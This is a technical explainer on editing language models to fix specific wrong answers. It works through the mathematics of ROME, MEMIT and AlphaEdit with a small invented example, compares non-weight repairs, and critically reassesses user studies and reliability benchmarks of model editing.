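Locate-then-edit methods calculate the weight change from a theory of where a model stores facts. In each layer of a language model, an attention step moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. The feed-forward network has two matrices. The first is used to compute a list of numbers $k$, and the second, $W$, turns $k$ into an output $v = Wk$. In this theory, $k$ is a key that identifies a subject, and $v$ is a value that holds facts about it.

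Meng and colleagues looked for the relevant layers by perturbing the model's internal activations, a method they call causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded all its activations, then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens. Over 1,000 facts, the average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then repeated the noisy run while restoring some of the original activations. Restoring a single activation at the subject's last token, in a middle layer, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. Feed-forward outputs contributed much more to the effect there than attention did (6.6 points against 1.6).

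Some names are exceptions to the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", the first word. An edit keyed to the last token could fail in such cases.

To change a fact, these methods first record the key that the subject produces. They then look for a new value by gradient descent, but on the layer's output rather than on any weights. They adjust the list of numbers $v$ until the model, with $v$ in place of the layer's normal output, gives the new answer. What remains is to find a change $\Delta$ for which

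$$(W + \Delta)k = v.$$

### The simplest update, with numbers

Let $r = v - Wk$ be the gap between the value we want and the value the layer now returns. The change must satisfy $\Delta k = r$. Many matrices do, and the natural choice is the smallest one, measured by the sum of its squared entries. Any part of a row of $\Delta$ that is at right angles to $k$ makes the change larger without affecting $\Delta k$, so in the smallest solution every row is a multiple of $k$:

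$$\Delta = \frac{r k^\top}{k^\top k}.$$

Multiplying by $k$ gives back $r$, as required.

In an invented layer with two numbers instead of thousands, suppose the first number in a value favours "walk" and the second favours "drive". Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The car-wash question has the key $k = (2, 1)$, so the layer returns $(2, 1)$ and the model says "walk". We want $v = (1, 3)$. Then $r = (-1, 2)$, $k^\top k = 5$, and

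$$\Delta = \frac{1}{5}\begin{pmatrix} -2 & -1 \\ 4 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.2 \\ 0.8 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new matrix turns $(2, 1)$ into $(1, 3)$, and the model says "drive".

For any other key $q$, the output changes by

$$\Delta q = r\,\frac{k^\top q}{k^\top k},$$

so the correction spreads to other questions in proportion to how much their keys overlap with $k$. A key at right angles to it, such as $(1, -2)$, is safe. But suppose the gift-card question has the key $(2, 0)$. Its overlap is 4/5, and its output moves from $(2, 0)$ to $(1.2, 1.6)$. The model now recommends driving there as well.

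This update is also equivalent to a fine-tuning step. If the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}\|Wk - v\|^2$, its gradient with respect to $W$ is $-r k^\top$, and one gradient descent step of size $1/(k^\top k)$ gives the same $\Delta$. MEND's edit for a single token is also a product of two vectors. The methods differ mainly in how they choose those vectors.

### What ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit add

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, print the simplest update as the formula for ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues introduced. The original has one more ingredient, which takes account of the keys already in use. Among all the changes that give the new value exactly, ROME chooses the one that least disturbs the layer's existing outputs:

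$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}, \qquad C = KK^\top.$$

The columns of $K$ are existing keys, and ROME estimates $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. The factor $C^{-1}$ shifts the change away from directions that common keys use heavily.

Suppose the existing keys in the invented layer are the gift-card key $(2, 0)$ and one other, $(0, 1)$. Then $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal, and $C^{-1}k = (0.5, 1)$. The output for the car-wash question is still $(1, 3)$, but the gift-card output is now $(1.5, 1.0)$, so the model still answers "walk". But the other key's output moves further than it does under the simplest update.

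ROME averages the key $k$ over 50 short random texts placed before the subject, so that the edit doesn't depend on one context. While searching for the new value $v$, it adds a penalty if the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" changes. This helps ensure that the model still describes a physicist as a physicist after the edit.

ROME edits one fact at a time. MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles thousands together. It stacks the new keys as the columns of $K_1$ and their gaps as the columns of $R$, and minimises the total squared error over old and new facts. The solution is

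$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \big(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\big)^{-1},$$

where $C_0$ is the estimate for existing keys multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect them. A new fact no longer has to fit exactly. With $C_0$ equal to $C$ in the invented layer, the car-wash output moves only two-thirds of the way to its target.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, for example layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It edits the lowest layer first and recalculates how much change is still needed before each later edit. With six layers, the first edit is meant to make a sixth of the change, the second a fifth of the remainder, and so on, so that each layer contributes about equally.

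AlphaEdit replaces the compromise with a constraint. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of $K_0$. They then find the directions at right angles to all of these keys, which mathematicians call the null space, and build a matrix $P$ that removes everything else from the weight change. Since $P K_0 = 0$,

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = W K_0,$$

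and the layer's outputs for the protected keys stay as they were. Within those directions, AlphaEdit minimises

$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2.$$

The first term fits the new values $V_1$, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects the keys $K_p$ of earlier edits.

If AlphaEdit protects only the gift-card key in the invented layer, it can change the second column of $W$ but not the first. Without the term that keeps the change small, it fully corrects the car-wash question and leaves the gift-card output unchanged. If it has to protect both existing keys, it has no direction left to change, so it can't make the edit.

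| Update | Car-wash output (was 2, 1; target 1, 3) | Gift-card output (was 2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 1, 3 | 1.2, 1.6 (now "drive") |
| ROME | 1, 3 | 1.5, 1.0 |
| MEMIT, one layer | 1.33, 2.33 | 1.67, 0.67 |
| AlphaEdit, gift-card key protected | 1, 3 | 2, 0 |

Hardly any of the thousands of directions in a real layer are completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if the sampled keys barely use it. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers only the facts in the sample. Suresh and Hariharan found that it weakened after about 5,000 successive edits.

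### When a failure is not a fact about a subject

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all need a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). *KEditVis* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes an interactive tool that helps users turn a wrong answer into triples and test prompts, a task that one of the experts consulted called tedious to do by hand. The tool also lets users compare different ranges of layers, since the usual presets are the same for every fact. Triples have a direction, so after teaching a model that the Space Needle is in Paris, users need a second edit to make it name the Space Needle when someone asks about landmarks in Paris.

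Commonsense failures often have no obvious subject. *CounterMoral* (2026) used ROME to edit moral judgements, taking the key from the last token of a phrase describing an action. The same method might work with "wash my car". But the evidence about where facts are stored comes from statements about named things, and Meng and colleagues say they did not investigate logical, spatial or numerical knowledge.

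Choosing "car wash" as the subject creates another problem. A language model processes text from left to right, so the key at a token depends only on the text up to that point. The keys at "car wash" are therefore identical in "The car wash is 50 metres away. I want to wash my car" and "The car wash is 50 metres away. I want to buy a gift card there". The edited layer returns the same new value for both, whatever $\Delta$ is. Later layers have to use the purpose of the trip to tell the questions apart, which the model was already failing to do.

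### Repairs that leave the weights alone

A system can also keep its corrections in an external memory. When a question arrives, the system compares it with the stored questions. If one is similar enough, the system uses the stored correction. Otherwise, the original model answers. Mitchell and colleagues tested a simple editor of this kind. A later system, SERAC, sends matching questions through a separate set of trained parameters.

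A question that matches no saved correction gets the same answer as before, so the method depends on how well it compares questions. The gift-card question shares most of its words with the car-wash question, while the rewording "My car is filthy and there's a car wash just down the street" shares few. If the gift-card question has a similarity score of 0.90 and the rewording has 0.80, any threshold low enough to accept the rewording also accepts the gift-card question. The memory also grows with every correction, so searching it takes more work.

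In-context editing puts the correction in the prompt. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds the prompt from three kinds of example. A COPY example states the new answer, an UPDATE example gives the same answer to a reworded question, and a RETAIN example shows a neighbouring question whose answer should stay the same. For the car wash question, a RETAIN example would be the gift card question with the answer "walk". In-context editing differs from the usual practice of retrieving documents to help a model answer, because the prompt has to override something the model has already learned without changing its other answers.

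More RETAIN examples protect neighbouring answers but can also make the edit fail. Wang, Jiang and colleagues therefore train a small selector that adds one example at a time and decides when to stop. It gets a reward if the model gives the new answer, minus a penalty if the model fails on a rewording or changes a neighbouring answer. An earlier selector, rewarded only for the new answer, learned to discard the RETAIN examples.

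The correction lasts only while the text is in the prompt, because the language model itself doesn't change. Other text in the prompt can also weaken the correction, as happened to the car-wash instruction in longer prompts.

### Averaging over a known shortcut

When the suspected cause of a failure is a shortcut, the developer can remove its influence without supplying any right answers. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, make one counterfactual edit of the input for each possible value of the shortcut and average the model's predictions:

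$$f_w(x) = \sum_{s} w_s\, M(\tau(x, s)).$$

Here $\tau(x, s)$ is the input rewritten so that the shortcut has the value $s$, $M$ is the probability the model gives, and the weights $w_s$ add up to one.

One task is to judge whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. The shortcut is the user's closing sentence, which says they think the solution is correct, think it is incorrect, or are unsure. Suppose the model gives a solution probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6 of being correct under those three sentences. Averaging these with equal weight gives 0.6, whichever sentence the user wrote.

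Equal weights can put the examples in the right order and still give the wrong probabilities. Under the researchers' assumptions, a shortcut shifts the model's log-odds by a fixed amount,

$$\log\frac{P(s \mid \text{label } 1)}{P(s \mid \text{label } 0)},$$

where the probabilities are those in the training data. Take their other task, telling attorneys from paralegals in short biographies, with gender as the shortcut. Suppose 95% of the attorneys in the training data are men and 95% of the paralegals are women. If the job description alone makes "attorney" 80% likely, the model says 98.7% for a man and 17.4% for a woman. The plain average is 58%. The ideal weights are the probabilities of each gender given that job description, 0.77 and 0.23, and they bring the answer back to 80%.

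A developer doesn't normally know those weights. One variant estimates them from how probable the model finds each rewritten text, and another system uses equal weights if that estimate seems unreliable. Matton and colleagues tested the method on six models, first fine-tuning them on data with a shortcut of this strength and then reversing the pattern. They measured how often a model scores a random example with one label above a random example with the other, where guessing gives 0.5. In the models trained to predict both the text and the label, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.73 for maths and from 0.27 to 0.93 for occupations. This was close to or better than retraining on balanced data. The reversal makes the starting scores about as bad as they could be. Without any fine-tuning, the occupation score rose only from 0.76 to 0.79.

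Averaging works only if the shortcut should never affect the answer. Distance misleads models about the car wash, but it is a good reason to walk to a shop 50 metres away and drive to one 5 kilometres away. Averaging over distances would remove both the error and the sensible behaviour. Averaging also adds no knowledge, so the model must already be able to answer from the rest of the input.

### What each repair needs

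| Method | What it needs from the failure | What else it needs | Access to weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Many varied examples with answers | Other inputs, if it uses a penalty | Yes |
| MEND | A question and the new answer | An editor trained on other edits, rewordings and unrelated inputs | Yes |
| ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | A subject, relation and new object | A sample of text to estimate existing keys | Yes |
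| External memory | A question and the new answer | A way to decide which questions match | No |
| In-context editing | A question and the new answer | Rewordings, neighbouring facts and room in the prompt | No |
| Averaging over a shortcut | The shortcut and its possible values | A reliable way to rewrite inputs, and the model's output probabilities | No |

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them its weights, but the companies choose which settings customers can change. ROME and MEND need the activations inside particular layers, which such services don't normally provide. Estimating the weights for averaging requires the probabilities of both the input text and the answer, and many commercial models don't return the input's probability.

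The bookmarked set also limits the choice between editing and fine-tuning. A triple can hold a fact, such as the new object for a named subject, but not the condition that separates washing the car from buying a gift card. Examples can show that condition if they include both cases, and fine-tuning can use as many examples as the developer can write. Two of the experts who advised Chen and colleagues said that large-scale changes are usually made by fine-tuning, and they saw knowledge editing as a tool for precise adjustments. *KEditVis* is designed for editing 1 to 100 facts at a time.

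## What happened when experts edited a model from bookmarked failures?

Wang and colleagues presented CommonsenseVIS in October 2023 at IEEE VIS, a conference on data visualisation. Ten people with experience of language models used it to examine a question-answering model, and the researchers describe how two of them saved failures and edited the model. The model is long out of date, but the study still illustrates what the scores from such a repair can and can't show.

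### The model and the tool

The model was the "large" version of UnifiedQA-v2, which takes a question with its options and generates an answer as text. Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi (2022), in *UnifiedQA-v2*, trained it on 20 datasets, including CommonsenseQA. The participants examined it on that benchmark's 1,221 validation questions, and it got 71% of them right. Because its training included questions of the same kind, this score is weaker evidence of common sense than a score on an unfamiliar benchmark would be. Khashabi and colleagues were unsure whether the gains from their broader training came from better language understanding or from memorising common questions.

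The tool uses ConceptNet to show which facts a question depends on. ConceptNet is a public network of over 21 million links between words and phrases, such as (air conditioning, AtLocation, house). Talmor and colleagues built CommonsenseQA from this network. They showed crowd workers a concept such as "river" and three others with the same relation to it, such as "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". The workers then wrote questions that only one of the three would answer. Each question comes with a relation, so the tool can show the model's accuracy for each relation.

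For each question, the tool looks for paths of at most two links between the question's words and the right answer. It then compares the words on these paths with the words that SHAP scores as important to the model's answer. An outside expert checked 100 questions and found that the paths covered the necessary knowledge in 91.

Another display is meant to show whether the model has learned a relation as a whole. The model represents each question and each answer as a list of numbers. If the rows of $X$ are questions and the rows of $Y$ are their answers, the tool finds the matrix $W$ that minimises

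$$\|XW - Y\|_2.$$

If the transformed questions are close to their answers, the user can take this as a sign that the model has learned the relation. But Wang and colleagues fitted $W$ only to questions the model had answered correctly, so a group of questions it got wrong may be far from their answers partly because they were left out of the fit. They also note that a model could capture a relation in a way that no linear transformation would reveal.

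Users can select a group of questions, reword them or change their options, run the model again and bookmark the failures. They repair these failures with a MEND editor, a small network that turns a correction into a weight change. Wang and colleagues trained the editor on CommonsenseQA questions and chose each new answer at random from the five options, so about four in five were wrong. The editor learned to install whatever answer it received. They also trained it to leave the model's answers to other CommonsenseQA questions unchanged, even the wrong ones. This training favours high accuracy on the saved questions and little change elsewhere, and it discourages the editor from correcting related errors.

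### Two experts, two repairs

One expert started with questions about causes, the second most common relation. The transformed questions didn't line up well with their answers, and the model got nearly every question in one outlying group wrong. Its important words in that group largely matched ConceptNet's, so the errors didn't seem to come from missing the relevant parts of the questions. Many of the words were about feelings, such as "happiness", "exhaustion" and "boredom". The expert suspected that the model hadn't learned what causes human emotions.

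He tested whether background details had confused the model by cutting questions down to the bare relation. When he asked about the result of releasing built-up energy, the model still chose "exhaustion" over the official answer, "wonderful", which makes that explanation less likely. But the model didn't necessarily lack knowledge, because exhaustion is a sensible result of releasing a lot of energy. He saved the failures and applied the edits.

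Another expert looked at the most common relation, where things are located. The model seemed to have learned it well overall, but the expert found a dense cluster of errors. In the worst group, the words that most influenced the model included "a", "the", "to" and "you". One question was about a man who wants air conditioning while he watches the game on Saturday. The right answer was "house", but the model chose "movie theatre", and "watches the game" was not among the words that most influenced its answer.

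The expert changed what the man was watching to things people don't usually see in a cinema, such as television or a live show. The model still answered "movie theatre", so he concluded that it associated the word "watch" with films. The edits suggest that the answer didn't depend on what the man was watching. To test the effect of "watch" itself, the expert would have needed to remove the word, for example by having the man read a newspaper. The SHAP scores are also hard to reconcile with his explanation, because "watch" should have scored highly if it led the model to answer "movie theatre". He searched for questions containing "movie", saved the ones the model had got wrong and edited the model.

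| | Causes of emotion | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on saved questions after the edit | 100% | 100% |
| Validation accuracy before | 71.01% | 71.01% |
| Validation accuracy after | 70.93% | 70.84% |
| Right answers out of 1,221 (calculated) | 867, then 866 | 867, then 865 |

### What a loss of one answer could hide

Both experts were satisfied with these results, since a net loss of one or two answers in 1,221 is tiny. But if the validation score still included the saved questions, the corrected answers to those questions would have hidden losses on other questions.

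Wang and colleagues did not calculate those losses, but the reported scores allow an estimate. Suppose an expert saved $k$ failures, all from the 1,221 questions, and a single edited model then answered all of them correctly. Let $L$ be the number of right answers it lost on the other questions and $G$ the number it gained there. For the first repair,

$$k + G - L = -1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L = k + 1 + G.$$

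The model therefore lost at least $k+1$ right answers elsewhere. For the second repair, it lost at least $k+2$. The researchers don't report $k$, so the values in this table are only examples:

| Saved failures ($k$) | Net loss elsewhere, emotion repair | Net loss elsewhere, film repair | Accuracy on the other questions, emotion repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 71.3% to 70.8% |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | 71.6% to 70.7% |
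| 20 | 21 | 22 | 72.2% to 70.4% |

Wang and colleagues also don't say whether the saved questions stayed in the scored set, or whether they scored a single model containing all the edits. If they instead applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model and averaged the scores, the formula wouldn't hold.

The conditions are probably still true. The participants were exploring the validation set when they saved their failures, and the tool lets users load the edited model, which suggests there was only one such model. Both final scores also correspond to a whole number of right answers out of 1,221. Only about 12% of percentages with two decimal places do, so two unrelated figures would both do so about 1.5% of the time.

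Even if the conditions hold, the harm is uncertain without the values of $L$ and $G$. With ten saved failures, 11 losses and no gains elsewhere would be strong evidence of damage to questions like these. Forty losses and 29 gains would give the same score but much weaker evidence of damage.

### The missing tests

The validation scores show no sign that either repair helped with other questions, but they were poorly suited to detecting this. The second expert appears to have saved all the failures that his search for "movie" found. If so, the validation set had no failures of that kind left for the repair to correct.

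Wang and colleagues report no results on held-out questions about the same relation or on another benchmark. They trained the editor with reworded questions but don't report how the edited model did on rewordings of the saved questions. The 100% figure therefore measures only reliability. The test for side effects may also have been contaminated, because the paper is inconsistent about where the editing examples came from. The main text lists the training and validation sets, while the supplement lists only the training set.

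They also didn't compare these repairs with edits to randomly chosen failures. The editor had learned to install any option, so it might have reached 100% on random failures too, with a similar effect on overall accuracy. In that case, the diagnoses would have helped the experts understand the model but wouldn't have improved the repair.

*Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023), published two months later, tested edits made with a version of MEMIT on a wider set of tasks, including paraphrases, reasoning, and neighbouring statements that an edit should or shouldn't affect. The edited models did well on all the tests, while the fine-tuned models tended to do well either on the statements that should change or on those that shouldn't, but not both.

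### Saved failures with doubtful answers

Some of the failures participants found were faults in the benchmark. The model answered "sea" to "Where is seaweed from?", but the official answer was "ocean". Another question asked what "a person with a what" can do, when it should have said "a person with a watch". If an expert saved the seaweed question and edited the model to say "ocean", the tool would count the edit as a successful repair.

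Such questions could stay in the benchmark because Talmor and colleagues kept a question if at least one of the two workers who answered it chose the official answer, even if the other preferred a different option.

In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) took 125 of the validation questions and asked people to rate how plausible each option was without seeing the others. In 22.4% of the questions, the option with the highest average rating was not the official answer. Most of these questions were ambiguous or had options that didn't fit the wording. That doesn't make the official answers wrong, and people who saw all five options still chose them about 70% of the time.

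But models fail these questions more often than the rest. Two of the models in the study, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B, scored 72.2%, close to UnifiedQA's 71%. Palta and colleagues' percentages imply that each model failed 32 of 115 questions. Of those failures, 12 of Llama's and 11 of Mistral's were on doubtful questions. If UnifiedQA's failures were similar, about a third of its 354 wrong answers would need checking before anyone used them in a repair.

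### What the user study measured

The ten participants were postgraduate students and alumni of one computer science department, all with at least two years' experience in developing and evaluating language models. Each session lasted about an hour, including 20 minutes for assigned tasks in which participants looked for groups of errors and tried to infer what the model had learned. No task required them to edit the model, and none of the questionnaire's 17 statements was about editing.

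On a five-point scale, participants rated the tool an average of 4.70 for helping them identify what knowledge a question tests and 4.40 for helping them infer how the model reasons. Their confidence in their own findings also averaged 4.40. The researchers didn't check whether those findings were correct, or whether people with a simpler tool would have found as much.

The researchers warn that probing "may lead to incorrect model understanding", and they suggest checking a conclusion with several explanation methods. One of the experts concluded that the model properly understood where things are in offices and rooms, because it correctly answered 90.00% of the location questions containing "office" and 88.89% of those containing "room". The researchers don't give the number of questions, but there could have been as few as 10 for "office" and 9 for "room". A model with 71% accuracy would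 get at least 9 out of 10 right about one time in six.

### Comparing and undoing edits in KEditVis

KEditVis, the 2026 tool for editing individual facts, lets users try several versions of an edit before choosing one. For each fact, one chart shows how much each layer changes the information passing through it, and another shows which words the model favours at each layer. The user picks several ranges of layers to edit, and the tool tests each on the original prompt, paraphrases and neighbouring facts. It also compares the model's activations and outputs on about 1,000 other prompts before and after the edit. The user can undo a bad edit by returning to the previous version of the model.

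Chen and colleagues demonstrate model editing with a deliberately false statement, that Microsoft developed the iPhone. Editing layers 6 to 12 made the model output the word "Microsoft" repeatedly. Editing layers 6 to 10 gave better results, but the model also said that Microsoft made the iPod. An error like this would barely change overall accuracy on a large benchmark. The user found it by reading the model's answers about related facts.

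The user then made a second edit, stating that the iPod is an Apple product. The model's score on neighbouring facts improved, but the iPod question was now part of the repair, so the user could no longer use it to test whether the model confused other Apple products with Microsoft's.

Twelve people took part in the user study, half of them experts in knowledge editing and three with no experience of it. They all completed three tasks, about the iPhone's manufacturer, US presidents, and the first winner of the Turing Award, a computer science prize. On average, they tried 5.8 ranges of layers per task. They gave the tool a usability score of 86.25 out of 100, and a score of 80.3 is enough to put a system in the top 10%.

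Chen and colleagues also compared the participants' final choices with three automatic choices: a fixed range of layers, a range chosen by an algorithm, and the best of six such ranges. Their editing score, which has a maximum of 1, combines success on the original prompt, its paraphrases and neighbouring facts.

| Task | Participants' average | Fixed range | Algorithm's choice | Best of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
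| iPhone manufacturer | 0.683 | 0.390 | 0.610 | About the same as participants |
| US presidents | 0.747 | 0.670 | 0.710 | 0.710 |
| Turing Award | About the same for all | | | |

In the Turing Award task, participants did better than some of the automatic choices on two other measures, agreement with reference texts and the variety of the model's wording.

The differences in the first two tasks are statistically significant, but they are weaker evidence than a sample of 12 would usually provide. The published averages, spreads and test statistics are what we would see if 11 participants had scored exactly 0.69 in the first task and 0.75 in the second, while the twelfth matched the algorithm's choice both times. So most participants probably chose the same layers or equally good ones. This suggests that people can use the tool consistently, but it doesn't show that the tool would produce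 better edits for other facts.

The study measured usability and the quality of three edits. It didn't test whether the edited models could reason from the new facts or scored higher on any benchmark. Activations and most outputs on other prompts hardly changed, which is evidence that the edits were local. The iPhone task can't show a gain in knowledge because the new statement was false.

### When the chosen layer depends on the wording

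A single wording of a fact can be an unreliable guide to which layers to edit. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for trying out editing methods on single examples. The researchers used causal tracing, which restores activations after adding noise, to find where GPT-2 XL stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Three wordings of the fact pointed to layers 16, 12 and 20, respectively. KEditVis uses different charts to guide the choice of layers, but it also starts from a particular wording, so users would be wise to check whether a paraphrase points to the same layers.

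Benz and colleagues also used ROME to edit a model so that it gave Elon Musk's birthplace as Germany instead of South Africa. Before the edit, the first word related to South Africa appeared among the model's ten most likely next words at layer 39. After the edit, "Germany" was already the most likely word at layer 24. The model gave the new answer, but the researchers argue that it didn't process the new fact the way it had processed the one it learned in training. This is a single example, and they recommend using the tool to explore ideas before testing them more systematically.

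## Does a repaired answer hold under new questions and later training?

Editing methods often score close to 100% on reliability, but researchers usually measure it under conditions that don't occur in real use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) remeasured it with ordinary question answering. Their question set, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three public collections: Natural Questions (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). One question is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and its answer is "Horacio Coppola".

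For each of the 12,715 questions that Llama 2 7B had got wrong, researchers took a fresh copy of the model, edited in the right answer and asked the question again. Across six editing methods, the edited copies answered an average of 38.5% correctly, whereas the usual tests give about 96%. A form of fine-tuning called FT-M did best, at 61.1%, followed by ROME (58.5%), MEMIT (55.2%) and MEND (33.3%). WISE and GRACE, which keep their edits in an added memory, scored 21.6% and 1.2%.

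Harder questions explain little of the gap. When Yang and colleagues switched to the ordinary test, the average score over three models also fell on the older editing benchmarks, from about 96% to 43.8% on ZsRE and 55.7% on CounterFact.

### Four differences between the tests

The answer to "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", which we can treat as three tokens, one per name. Suppose an edited model, generating on its own, would start its answer with "Albert".

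Researchers usually test an edit with the exact prompt they used to make it. Yang and colleagues instead precede that prompt with an instruction to answer the question, as many applications do.

The usual test also uses teacher forcing, which replaces each wrong token with the correct one before the model predicts the next. The model's "Albert" counts as an error, but the test then replaces it with "Wilhelm", which makes "Conrad" and "Röntgen" easy to predict. A user can't supply the right first name, so in practice the model would have to continue from "Albert".

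The usual test cuts off the model's output at the length of the correct answer, which here is three tokens. When one edited model had to end its answer without this cutoff, it kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen".

Finally, the usual test gives credit for partial matches. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a question $x$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_t = y_t\big], \qquad \hat{y}_t = \arg\max_a\, p(a \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

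The model that started with "Albert" gets two tokens out of three right, so it scores 0.67. In the ordinary test, another language model judges the whole answer right or wrong.

Yang and colleagues varied these conditions separately on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 questions. Some of their results form a sequence in which each row keeps the changes from the rows above:

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
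|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
| With an instruction in the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Without teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| With a judge instead of partial credit | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| With the model deciding when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

The average falls from 97% to 34%, and the biggest drops come from removing teacher forcing (19 points) and letting the model decide when to stop (20 points). But the size of each effect depends on what else has changed, as it does when deleting parts of a prompt. Without the instruction, letting the model decide when to stop lowers FT-M's score from 100% to 20.2%. The instruction makes the new answer harder to recall but helps the model stop.

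Some of this loss occurs because a model gives the right answer and then fails to stop, as when it repeats Röntgen's name ten times. The model hasn't lost the knowledge in these cases. Other continuations cast doubt on whether the model can use the fact. One edited model was asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, an odd question whose official answer is "April 1st", and wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

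The gap also appears in diffusion language models, a newer type that fills in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, built an editor for two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. Its reliability on CounterFact was 98.1% for LLaDA-8B and 99.9% for Dream-7B. On 2,272 QAEdit questions that each model had got completely wrong, the edited models gave fully correct answers to 17.6% and 23.8%. When the researchers reworded the questions, these figures fell to 12.6% and 20.2%, and most of the other answers didn't earn even partial credit.

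### A thousand edits to one model

A developer with a bookmarked set needs one model that contains all the repairs. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits to the same model, one after another, using questions that all three of their models had failed. Under the ordinary test, the final models answered only about 9% of the questions correctly on average. The paper's text reports this as the average without FT-M, but the published scores show that it includes FT-M. FT-M averaged 40.5%, and the other methods about 2.8%.

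FT-M led, but its locality fell to about 9%. GRACE had the opposite problem, with perfect locality but a reliability of about 2%. MEND scored zero on every model, probably because its editor had learned to change the original weights, and each edit moved the model further from them.

To see when the damage happens, the researchers used MEMIT to make 100 edits in five batches of 20. The first batch worked well initially, but its score fell sharply as later batches were added, and those batches were less successful from the start. MEMIT did best when it made all its edits in a single batch, but none of the methods they tried in batches reached 30% with 1,000 edits.

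Such a collapse isn't inevitable. Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits to a version of Llama 3 8B in batches of 100, adding each finished batch to the facts that later batches had to preserve. When they used the editing method MEMIT, the model gave the exact new answer to 95.5% of ZsRE questions. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one at a time with MEMIT, the model scored 5.2% on the same benchmark, even under the usual test. Liu and colleagues' result shows that a model can keep thousands of edits, but not that it would stop after giving the answer.

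### "Is not" and "true or false"

Liu and colleagues tested whether edited models respond to the meaning of the new statement. One of their edits says that the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, is English. An edited model should complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it shouldn't give that answer after "is not". The researchers also showed models the full statement and asked whether it was true or false.

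They tested nine related editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, both tuned to follow instructions. These are the results for MEMIT on their four benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" | Statement judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama, ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 64.4% |
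| Llama, MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 32.8% |
| Llama, Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 60.9% |
| Qwen, Multi-CounterFact | 93.4% | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| Qwen, ZsRE | 96.5% | 88.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen, MQuAKE | 69.9% | 45.6% | 14.9% |
| Qwen, Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0% | 14.8% | 13.6% |

On three of the four benchmarks, adding "not" to the prompt made surprisingly little difference to how often the edited models gave the new answer. Liu and colleagues describe a collapse on all four, but on Wiki-CounterFact the edited models rarely gave the new answer after "is not". Wiki-CounterFact looks more like the others on a looser measure, which checks only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. The edited Llama still assigned the new answer a higher probability in 80.3% of that benchmark's negated prompts.

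The researchers also tried the reverse. They edited models with negative statements, such as that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English, and then tested them without the "not". On Multi-CounterFact, Llama still gave the answer the edit had negated, such as "English", 81.5% of the time.

Word order helps explain both results. As with the car-wash and gift-card questions, the words that distinguish the two prompts come after the subject, so the edited layer returns the same value for both. An edit that has to make "English" likely after "is not" can do so most easily by attaching "English" to the name, which also makes it likely after "is".

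Liu and colleagues conclude that editing probably works through shortcuts of this kind. But they don't report how the unedited models complete the same negated prompts, so we can't tell how much of the problem comes from editing. If an unedited model completed "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French" 70% of the time, it would handle the negation of a fact from its original training as badly as the edited model handles the negation of the new one. If it did so only 5% of the time, the problem would come from the edit.

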